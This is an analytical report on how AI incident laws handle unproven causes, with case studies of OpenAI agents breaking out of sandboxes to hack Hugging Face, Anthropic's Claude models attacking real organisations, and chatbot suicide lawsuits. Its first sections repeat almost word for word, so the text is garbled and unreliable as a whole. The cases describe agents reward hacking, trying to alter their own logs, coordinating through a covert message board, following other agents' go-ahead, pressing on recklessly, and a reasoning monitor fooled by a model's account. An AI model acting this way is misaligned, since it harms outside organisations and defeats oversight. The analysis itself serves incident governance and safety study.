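# Should AI incident rules act on causes that remain unproven?

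## What an unproven cause is, and what the law already requires

AI incident rules are the laws and company procedures that govern what happens after an artificial intelligence system does harm or comes close to it. They specify whom a company must tell, which records it must keep, and who can restrict the system afterwards. The main ones are recent. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, California adopted a law called SB 53 in 2025, and New York's legislature finalized its own act in 2026.

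AI incident rules all have to deal with an early stage when something has gone wrong, the people who have looked into it disagree about why, and somebody at the company or the regulator has to choose what to change now. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists among recent harms a case in which an AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code. Suppose the developer blames a badly worded instruction, while an outside researcher suspects that the model tends to work around its limits. Better instructions will not stop the next deletion if the researcher is right, and retraining the model would be expensive and would not fix the fault if the developer is right. An investigation to find the cause may take months, while other customers keep using the same system.

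### Terms

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or in which someone credibly alleges that it did. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as when the system issues the command to delete the code but a permission error stops it. A root cause is an underlying condition without which the incident would not have happened, and many incidents have several. If the deletion needed both a vague instruction and an account with the right to erase everything, both are root causes, because removing either would have saved the code. A contributing factor makes an incident more likely or more damaging but is not necessary for it, as an out-of-date backup would be here. An unproven cause is a suspected cause that has some evidence behind it but that investigators have not established to the standard they normally require.

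Other writers define these terms differently. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents, and use "hazard" for a condition of the system that has not yet led to any event. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, counts only events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection to which anyone can submit, includes "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system "is implicated". Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare these definitions and find that the important distinction is between realised and potential harm.

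Despite the shared wording, the OECD and the database also differ over causation. Under the OECD's definition, an event is strictly an incident only if the AI system in fact led to the harm, whereas the database's editors can log one on an allegation alone. The looser standard can work for a database, but a legislature that attaches duties and fines to the word "incident" has to decide how sure a company must be of the cause before those duties begin.

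### Four kinds of doubt

People may mean different things when they call a cause "disputed". Sometimes they doubt that the AI caused the harm at all. For example, a doctor reads a faulty AI summary and prescribes the wrong drug, and nobody can tell whether she would have made the same mistake without the summary.

In other cases, the AI clearly played a part, but people disagree about which of several known failures mattered. In the deleted-code case, engineers might find the vague instruction, the over-broad permissions and an alert that nobody read, and still not know which was decisive. Sidhu and colleagues describe a framework by Ezell and colleagues for sorting possible causes. It separates system factors, such as training data, from contextual ones, such as the tools an AI agent can reach or hostile text that someone has planted in its input, and treats errors such as misreading a request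 as a further category. Another scheme, the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, gives users a simple, honest way to record an unproven cause by having them mark each label "known" or "potential".

It is harder to establish why the model behaved as it did, because logs can show every command an agent issued without showing why it issued them. The commands that deleted the code could have come from misalignment, a tendency to act against what developers or users intend. They could also have come from reward hacking, a habit of earning high scores in training in ways the designers did not intend, or from a simple misreading of the task. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an introduction to the law for the public, gives this difficulty as one reason for having rules, saying that it is "often not possible to find out why" a system took a particular action. Its example is a job applicant who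 may have been treated unfairly and has no good way to check.

Lastly, doubt can persist because evidence is missing or someone is withholding it. For example, a company may delete its logs after thirty days and receive a complaint on the fortieth. Sidhu and colleagues give several reasons to expect this often with AI. Signs of an incident may be spread across a cloud provider, a model developer and the firm that built the final product. The firm running the system cannot always see what context its users supplied, and the memory systems of current agents may not let an investigator trace what happened. Keeping more data creates a privacy risk, since attackers can sometimes identify people from anonymised records. Sidhu and colleagues also cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. When monitors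 miss an incident, there may be nothing to prompt anyone to save the records.

These doubts call for different remedies. Engineers may learn which permission mattered if they have more weeks to study the logs, but the extra time will not recover a deleted transcript. Even a perfect transcript may not resolve the doctor's case, because the question there is what she would have done otherwise.

### What each response costs, and how much proof it needs

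A company or regulator facing an unproven cause has several options besides waiting. Roughly from least to most burdensome, it can report the incident, preserve the evidence, investigate, restrict the system temporarily, or change the rules permanently.

Reporting takes some staff time at the company and at the authority that receives the report, and more if officials have to read each one. Preserving evidence requires storage and somewhat reduces privacy. An investigation occupies skilled people for weeks and may need access to material the developer regards as secret. A temporary restriction takes a working product away from people who rely on it. A permanent rule can do so indefinitely, and can also remove products made by companies that had no part in the incident.

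It would be odd to require the same proof for every measure, because some cost far more than others. Suppose a repeat of the incident would cost €10 million. A measure that would prevent the repeat and costs €10,000 is worth taking if the suspected cause has at least one chance in a thousand of being real. A measure that costs €2 million needs at least one chance in five. This break-even probability, the action threshold, is the cost of the measure divided by the harm it would avert if the suspicion were correct. The calculation is rough, because a report only makes later steps possible and averts nothing by itself, and the size of the harm is often as uncertain as the cause.

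Whether a mistake can be undone matters as well as cost. A company can correct a mistaken report, and a regulator can lift a mistaken restriction, though the company cannot get back the lost months. Nobody can recover logs that a server has overwritten. The case for preserving evidence on thin suspicion is therefore stronger than its cost ranking suggests, and I would make it the first step.

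## What an unproven cause is, and what the law already requires

AI incident rules are the laws and company procedures that govern what happens after an AI system does harm or comes close to it. They determine whom a company must tell, which records it must keep, and who can restrict the system afterwards. The main ones are the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024; California's SB 53, a 2025 statute; and New York's act, which the state legislature finalized in 2026.

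Sometimes the people who have looked into an AI incident disagree about its cause, but somebody at the company or the regulator still has to choose what to change now. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists a recent case in which an AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code. Suppose the developer blames a badly worded instruction, while an outside researcher suspects that the model tends to work around its limits. Better instructions will not prevent another deletion if the researcher is right, but if the developer is right, retraining the model would be expensive and would not fix the fault. The investigation may take months, and other customers will keep using the same system in the meantime.

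### Terms

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or someone credibly alleges that it did. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, as when the system issues the command to delete the code but a permission error stops it. A root cause is an underlying condition without which the incident would not have happened, and many incidents have several. If the deletion needed both a vague instruction and an account with the right to erase everything, each is a root cause, because removing either would have saved the code. A contributing factor, such as an out-of-date backup in this example, makes an incident more likely or more damaging but is not necessary for it to happen. An unproven cause is a suspected cause that has some evidence behind it but that investigators have not established to the standard they normally require.

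Others define an incident differently. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents, and use "hazard" for a condition of the system that has not yet led to any event. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, counts only events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection open to submissions from anyone, includes "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system "is implicated". In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compare these definitions and find that the important distinction is between realised and potential harm.

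The same wording also obscures a difference over causation. Under the OECD's definition, an event is strictly an incident only if the AI system led to the harm, whereas the database's editors can log an event on the basis of an allegation. That looser standard is acceptable for a database, but a legislature that attaches duties and fines to the word "incident" has to decide how sure a company must be that its system caused the harm before the duty begins.

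### Four kinds of doubt

People who call a cause "disputed" may mean different things. Sometimes they doubt that the AI caused the harm at all. For example, a doctor reads a faulty AI summary and prescribes the wrong drug, and nobody can tell whether she would have made the same mistake without the summary.

In other cases, the AI clearly played a part, but people dispute which of several known failures mattered. In the deleted-code case, engineers might find the vague instruction, the over-broad permissions and the unread alert, and still not know which of them caused the deletion. Sidhu and colleagues describe a framework by Ezell and colleagues for sorting possible causes. It separates system factors, such as training data, from contextual factors, such as the tools an AI agent can use or hostile text planted in its input. Errors such as misreading a request form a further category. In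 another scheme, the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, users mark each label "known" or "potential", which is a simple and honest way to record an unproven cause.

It is harder to establish why the model behaved as it did. Logs can show every command an agent issued without showing why it issued them. The commands that deleted the code could have come from misalignment (a tendency to act against what developers or users intend), reward hacking (a habit of earning high scores in training by routes the designers did not intend), or a misreading of the task. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an introduction to the law for the public, gives this difficulty as one reason for having rules, because it is "often not possible to find out why" a system took a particular action. Its example is a job applicant who may have been treated unfairly and has no good way to check.

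Doubt can also persist because evidence is missing or someone is withholding it. For example, a company may delete its logs after thirty days and receive a complaint on the fortieth. Sidhu and colleagues give several reasons to expect this with AI. The signs of an incident may be spread across a cloud provider, a model developer and the firm that built the final product. The firm running the system cannot always see what context its users supplied, and an investigator may not be able to trace what happened through the memory systems of current agents. Keeping more data creates a privacy risk, since attackers can sometimes recover sensitive details from records that a company has tried to anonymise. Nobody may think to save the records if automated monitors miss an incident, and the same paper cites an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than monitors,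 reported 38.3% of the cases.

These doubts need different remedies. Engineers may learn which permission mattered by studying the logs for more weeks, but that will not recover a deleted transcript. Even a perfect transcript may not resolve the doctor's case, because the question there is what she would have done otherwise.

### What each response costs, and how much proof it needs

A company or regulator facing an unproven cause has more choices than acting or waiting. It can report the incident, preserve the evidence, investigate, restrict the system temporarily, or change the rules permanently. These options are listed roughly from least to most burdensome.

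Reporting takes some staff time at the company and at the authority that receives the report, and more if officials have to read each report by hand. Preserving evidence requires storage and reduces privacy somewhat. An investigation occupies skilled people for weeks and may need access to material that the developer considers secret. A temporary restriction takes a working product away from the people who rely on it. A permanent rule can keep products away from users indefinitely, including products from companies that had no part in the incident.

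It would be odd to require the same proof for every measure. Suppose a repeat of the incident would cost €10 million. A measure that would prevent the repeat and costs €10,000 is worth taking if the suspected cause has at least one chance in a thousand of being real. A measure that costs €2 million needs at least one chance in five. This break-even probability, called the action threshold, is the cost of the measure divided by the harm it would prevent if the suspicion were correct. The calculation is rough because a report prevents no harm by itself and only makes later steps possible, and because the size of the harm is often as uncertain as the cause.

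Whether a step can be reversed also matters. A company can correct a mistaken report, and a regulator can lift a mistaken restriction, though the company can't get back the months it lost. Nobody can recover overwritten logs. The case for preserving evidence on weak suspicion is therefore stronger than its place in the ranking suggests.

European law already works in roughly this way, requiring stronger grounds for stronger measures. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives new powers to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI. These powers cover, with exceptions, systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The office may order a company to retain any data and documents it considers necessary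 to check compliance, and the regulation sets no level of suspicion for that order. To open a formal investigation, the office needs "reasonable grounds to suspect non-compliance". Before it can fine a company for breaking the rules, it must send the company its preliminary findings and then find that the company broke the rules.

These provisions, though, concern a suspected breach of a rule, which is different from a suspected cause. A company can miss a reporting deadline for an incident its system did not cause, and a system can cause harm even if its maker complied with every rule.

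### Reporting duties in force and pending

Legislators have gone further in requiring incident reports, the least burdensome response, than in requiring any other. None of the four legal instruments that matter most for developers of advanced AI requires a company to wait for a proven root cause before it reports.

| Instrument | Who reports | Status in December 2026 | Time limit for the first report | Near misses |
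|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 10 for a death; 15 otherwise | Not covered |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | In use; voluntary, but supports a binding duty | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Only as background to a serious incident |
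| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | In force | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only certain deception by a model |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | As in California |

Article 73 addresses causation most explicitly. A provider must report a serious incident immediately after establishing a causal link between its system and the incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one, and in any case within the time limit. After a death, a suspected link is enough. The provider may file an incomplete report first and a complete one later. It must also investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This last requirement addresses an old problem in accident investigation, where people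 rushing to find the fault disturb the evidence.

The link in question is only between the system and the harm. The duty begins even if the provider does not know why the model acted as it did or which of several failures was decisive. Nobody has settled how likely "reasonable likelihood" is. The Commission issued draft guidance in September 2025. It covers how to assess causality and when a provider counts as aware of an incident, according to *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. After the Omnibus appeared in late July 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum reported in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* that the Commission had still not published the final version.

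When the Commission released the draft, it expected the duty to apply from August 2026, but that date has also moved. The Omnibus postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, though it does not list Article 73 itself among the postponed provisions. Until those rules apply, a duty on providers of high-risk systems has little practical effect. Latvijas Banka therefore dates the reporting duty to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Once the duty applies, providers supervised by the AI Office will report to it instead of to national authorities.

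The reporting duty's aims are in tension. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), the notice that opened the consultation on the draft, lists early detection of risks and accountability among them. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries in the United States and found that systems with both aims are rare, because the two tend to need opposite designs. People report early and candidly when a report cannot hurt them. If the same report can lead to a fine, a provider has a reason to delay deciding that a causal link is reasonably likely. The outer deadlines in Article 73 limit that delay but do not make the eventual report more candid.

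The European duty on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, when the relevant chapter of the Act took effect. Enforcement began a year later, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Signatories to the code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, undertake to include a root-cause analysis in their reports on serious incidents. This analysis should describe the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including any safeguards that failed.

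Companies do not have to supply a definitive root cause at once. The Commission's reporting template, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, begins with "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?", and leaves definitive root causes to the final report. The first answer is therefore an unproven cause, and the Commission receives it as one. The OECD's reporting framework has separate entries from the start for direct causes, contributing factors, and categories such as human error and misuse. Sidhu and colleagues worry that open questions with little guidance will produce uninformative answers unless a formal investigation follows. That seems a fair worry, although a company that has to select "human error" in its first week may find it awkward to change that answer later.

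California's SB 53 instead defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four kinds of event, without using a phrase like "reasonable likelihood". Three require actual harm: death or injury from unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it up), death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a model using "deceptive techniques" against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happened in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

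The deception clause is the only provision in either state's law that covers events without harm, and it is also where an unproven cause undermines the rule most. Engineers are likely to disagree about whether a model deceived its developer or made an error that looked like deception. A company can report under Article 73 without taking a view on why the model acted, but California's deception clause requires it to take one before it knows whether it must report. New York's RAISE Act has the same difficulty because the legislature adopted California's definition in the final amendments. An earlier version had tied safety incidents to thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

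Near misses thus fall largely outside all four instruments. Mature high-risk industries collect them systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI. Some researchers want the law to require companies to report every near miss; the objection is that this would burden both those who write the reports and those who must read them. The 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has already tested what the AI Act covers. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that the Act did require a report of that incident but that future incidents may escape the duty. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported in November that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

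## AI incidents whose causes are still disputed

In July 2026, the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic each found that their AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. Both companies halted work within days, long before they could explain why the agents had done it. In lawsuits over suicides, families and the makers of consumer chatbots disagree about a more basic question, whether the product caused the deaths at all.

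### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the tests in sandboxes, isolated computers that should have had no internet access, and left off many of the safeguards used in its public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got out through a shared service on the company's research network, which they also used as a message board. They then went online to look for anything that might help with the test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

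Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. It then asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the groups counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

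OpenAI names four patterns of misaligned behaviour that contributed to the incident. It states some of its causal claims as findings and others only as beliefs.

It calls reward hacking "a primary driver", because the agents were trying to get the test's answers without solving the problems. Staff who reviewed the research model's training found that during one run it had increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of its tools, and that training had rewarded this. OpenAI says only that this training "may have contributed" to the events of July.

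The agents also rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible, and OpenAI states as a finding that this persistence was a key driver of the behaviour. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. These figures show that difficulty mattered, but a stuck agent has more reason to ask for help, whatever made it willing to break out. The figures therefore explain when the behaviour arose better than why the agents were willing to engage in it.

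OpenAI's claims about unauthorised communication are the most tentative. The company trains its models to work in teams through an approved tool, and it "believe[s]" that agents on separate tasks began to contact one another because they generalised from that training. Its technical report on the incident adds that training then rewarded some of these contacts, which "likely" made a message board a more obvious idea.

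Agents took up goals from one another. One agent noted that it should not attack a real company and paused, then proceeded after another agent posted a go-ahead on a shared board. Others read the same board and refused to take part. OpenAI's post documents this from the agents' written reasoning but does not trace the behavior to anything in training.

METR and Redwood Research disagree with part of this account. They told Forlini that the agents could already produce the answer to any task before they attacked Hugging Face. They think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had got by cheating. The agents also tried to alter the logs of their own actions. OpenAI partly agrees. It found that many agents had held the right answer for days and kept attacking because they expected the scorer to check their method,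 although OpenAI's version made no such check. The remedy depends on the agents' motive. Removing the unsolvable tasks from the test would remove most of their reason to attack Hugging Face if they went there for answers, but if they went to hide their cheating, an agent with a merely difficult task might do the same.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, think that all of this starts in the wrong place. In their view a model's outputs result from decisions that people made, and the incident was a set of conventional failures in technical safeguards and management. An investigation that begins with the model's behaviour, they argue, risks building the company's defence for it. They support this with a timeline that they drew mainly from OpenAI's own disclosures:

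- **26 May:** An internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. Nobody shut anything down.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network. Staff traced it to the security test and advised that they did not need to stop the run.
- **5 to 7 July:** Another alert revealed that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service. OpenAI made partial fixes and resumed the tests on 7 July.
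- **10 to 13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **19 to 29 July:** A further alert led OpenAI to discover its part in the breach. It shut down the research models on 23 July, stopped training and running them on 25 July, and found a last copy still active on 29 July.

The final entry is slightly unfair to OpenAI, whose staff stopped the test soon after the alert of 19 July. The earlier entries are harder to answer. The staff who responded on 27 June had already worked out that agents were using the service as a message board. Yet OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July compromise did not know about the board or grasp its significance, even though the company had had the information for more than a week.

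OpenAI acknowledges these failures. It lists missing safeguards and slow escalation among the contributing factors, without the hedges it attaches to its claims about training. It also found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Agents attacked infrastructure far less often when OpenAI gave them the instructions and software that surround its public products, in some tests less than 1% as often.

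Much of the dispute is therefore about which failure to call the cause. Each side can point to a root cause, because the intrusion required both models that were willing to attempt it and a company that let the tests continue after several warnings. But Nguyen and colleagues go further and write that there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. That claim is harder to accept given OpenAI's experience in September, after it had strengthened its safeguards.

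The company began those changes long before it published an explanation. Immediately after the incident, it stopped running its most advanced models on research work in which they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, and it then cleared each kind of work separately. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, eight days before the technical report, announced further measures. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while staff ran smaller experiments and tested the safeguards.

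OpenAI also put new limits on what its research systems could reach, and extended automatic monitoring to all training and testing that involves tool use by models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the intrusion. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. If staff receive a severe alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, staff did the opposite and let the run continue without fully understanding it.

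It is unclear how much of this was a response to Hugging Face. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The company had also found preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model that took no part in the attack, might have critical hacking abilities. Its safety policy committed it to pausing development at that point. Isolation and monitoring make sense as a response to either the attack or the evidence about Astra, and whether one blames the models or the managers. Only some of the changes depend on OpenAI's explanation of the models' behaviour, chiefly new training that rewards agents for stopping when a task is broken and teaches them to distrust instructions from other agents.

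In September agents escaped a sandbox again, and OpenAI paused training for a second time. The upgrades it had made after July were insufficient, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026). Simple neglect is a less convincing explanation here than it was for June, because by September the company had staff working on containment full time and knew what its agents could do. One could still blame management for doing the repairs badly. On 23 October the company announced that it had resumed training its most advanced models, with internet access barred, as BNN Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company set its strongest models to attack the new barriers before restarting.

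### Anthropic's security tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs of its own model, Claude. The review began on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day after reviewers found signs that Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day, they had identified three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The first two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the access.

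In every case Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that had built the tests. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

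Anthropic first explained the incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026. It judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure (a harness is the software through which a model acts). According to the company, Claude treated real systems as part of the exercise because its instructions said it could not reach anything outside the exercise, and the company thought this arguably reasonable. Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models, a research model, had stopped without prompting.

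There was already some reason to doubt this. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a connection left open by mistake could not explain those actions.

Anthropic withdrew much of its first explanation in a later assessment, which also covers a fourth incident, from January 2026, that the first search had missed. The company now finds two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence selectively to justify continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm. It also said that it should not have relied only on Claude's statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

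The new evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. When investigators reran the model from points within the incident and made it clearer that the target was real, it behaved in much the same way and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7's behaviour looks more like carelessness. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack, and it attacked much less often when investigators added hints that nobody had authorised it. Anthropic had been reassured by its research model's decision to stop in the original run, but that decision may have been luck, because the model kept attacking in most of the reruns.

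Anthropic did not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning. In August it had suggested that the incidents were at least partly due to flawed training tasks, which a model can pass only or most easily by cheating. It tested the idea by training a model on 80 such tasks. That model broke out of simulated sandboxes and attacked simulated outside companies, which Anthropic's public models did not do to the same degree. The test shows that flawed tasks can produce reckless behaviour, but not that they did so in Claude. Anthropic also found examples of biased reasoning in training records, but they did not become more common as training went on, which is, if anything, evidence against flawed tasks as the cause.

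The company still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended, so the open connection is a root cause under both explanations. The later assessment differs from the earlier explanation on whether closing that connection would be enough.

Anthropic had already made most of its changes when it published that assessment, and it described many of them in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

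| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic paused, changed or resumed | Its explanation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April | Froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and repaired or removed flawed ones; began a company-wide security effort | None, as it did not yet know of the incidents |
| 23 July | Stopped all cybersecurity tests | None yet |
| 30 July | Promised wider monitoring and stricter checks on outside firms | Closer to an operational failure |
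| Late July and August | Paused higher-risk training tasks for several weeks; installed a system that blocks escape attempts as they happen; moved high-risk internal tests to stronger sandboxes; set rules for outside testers | Investigation under way |
| By 31 August | Resumed internal and external cybersecurity tests and most reinforcement learning; kept some high-risk training tasks on hold | Operational failure plus two alignment problems, as a preliminary finding |
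| After 31 August | Reported new pre-release tests for the behaviours seen in the incidents | Two forms of misalignment, with no single root cause |

The explanation changed in stages, and by the end of August the company had partly abandoned its July position. But it stopped the tests on 23 July, before it had any explanation, and better sandboxes were worth having under every later explanation. The spring repairs should not count as a response to the incidents, although Anthropic suspects that they prevented worse incidents.

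The findings may not have caused the pauses. After the OpenAI incident, safety experts published an open letter calling for coordinated limits on the pace of AI development, and both companies endorsed it within hours. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry saw the training pauses at both companies as a direct result of the letter.

A later finding shows why the explanation matters even for a general safeguard. Anthropic tested several monitors on the incident records. Its live blocking system reliably caught the behaviour, but a monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was only a simulation. That weakness would have mattered much less if the problem had been only an open connection. A company that suspects a model's reasoning is biased has a reason to prefer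 monitors that judge the model by its actions.

### Suicides after chatbot use

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a service where people talk with AI characters. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February, aged 14, after months of conversations with one of the characters. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who had died in April at 16, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide with their son at length and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed that November, four of them over suicides.

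The records in the Raine case are unusually complete because a chatbot's conversations survive as text, but they do not settle what caused Adam Raine's death. His parents blame design choices that they say made ChatGPT agreeable and kept him talking. In its reply to the court, OpenAI denied causing the death. It said that Adam had had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that he had got around its protections, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Even if both sides are right about what the transcripts contain, the court would still have to decide what Adam would have done without the chatbot. The transcripts cannot show this, just as nobody can say what a doctor would have prescribed without a faulty AI summary.

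Counting deaths also does little to settle whether chatbots cause suicides. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. In a group that large and at such risk, some people would die by suicide even if the chatbot had no effect on them or helped more people than it harmed. To find out whether chatbots raise the number of suicides, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who do not use them. A transcript can show the narrower point that a product responded badly to a particular person.

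On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI admitted a fault of this narrower kind, acknowledging that its safeguards can become less reliable over long conversations. A company can fix such a fault without conceding that it caused a death, and OpenAI soon began to add protections. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls, which let parents set hours when a child cannot use ChatGPT and alert them if the system detects signs of acute distress. It also began work on estimating users' ages so it could apply stricter settings to those who appeared to be under 18. Character.AI went further in October 2025, when it announced that it would stop minors from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. The ban took full effect in late November.

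In the same months, California's legislature passed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that has applied since 1 January 2026. Companies must have and publish a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. If they know that a user is a minor, they must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit content. None of these duties depends on proof that chatbots cause suicide. Causation must be proved only when someone sues under the law, because they must show that a violation injured them.

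On the day Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred minors from using companion chatbots foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom objected that this might amount to a total ban for minors. The two decisions fit the idea that a more restrictive measure needs stronger proof. A referral to a crisis line imposes little burden and can help a person in danger whatever the cause. Taking chatbots away from all minors is worthwhile only if the conversations themselves do more harm than good. Character.AI nonetheless adopted much of this restriction voluntarily about two weeks later, with lawsuits pending against it.

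Courts have so far done little to resolve the question of cause. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed, but at that stage the judge only had to decide whether her allegations, if true, could support a case. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and with families in several other states, so no jury will decide whether the chatbot caused those deaths. OpenAI disputed causation in its reply to the Raines.

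### The three cases compared

| Case | Kind of doubt | Action taken before anyone settled the cause | Did the action depend on one explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Why the models acted as they did, and whether their behaviour or the company's management mattered more | Two-week training pause; largest run on hold; stronger isolation; wider monitoring; new alignment training | Mostly no; the new alignment training relies on OpenAI's account of the models |
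| Anthropic's security tests | Why the models acted as they did | Pauses in testing and some training; stronger sandboxes; live blocking; rules for outside testers | Mostly no; but a monitor that trusts a model's reasoning works less well if that reasoning is biased |
| Suicides after chatbot use | Whether the product caused the harm at all | Parental controls; Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors; California's SB 243 | No for crisis referrals; yes for the ban, which assumes that the conversations do harm |

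## The case for acting before the cause is proved

In all three cases, companies or legislators changed something before anyone had established the cause. Defenders of acting early think this is usually right. They argue that how much evidence a measure needs depends on how burdensome it is and how much harm it could prevent, so a suspicion too weak to assign blame can still justify a precaution. The argument is much older than AI, and one of its clearest statements comes from medicine.

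### Bradford Hill's graded standard

Austin Bradford Hill was a British statistician who, with the doctor Richard Doll, helped establish that smoking causes lung cancer. In a 1965 lecture on occupational disease, published as *The Environment and Disease* (Hill, 1965), he asked when an observed link between a working condition and an illness should be considered causal. Textbooks cite the lecture for its nine considerations, such as the strength of the link and whether different researchers keep finding it. Hill did not regard any of them as indispensable.

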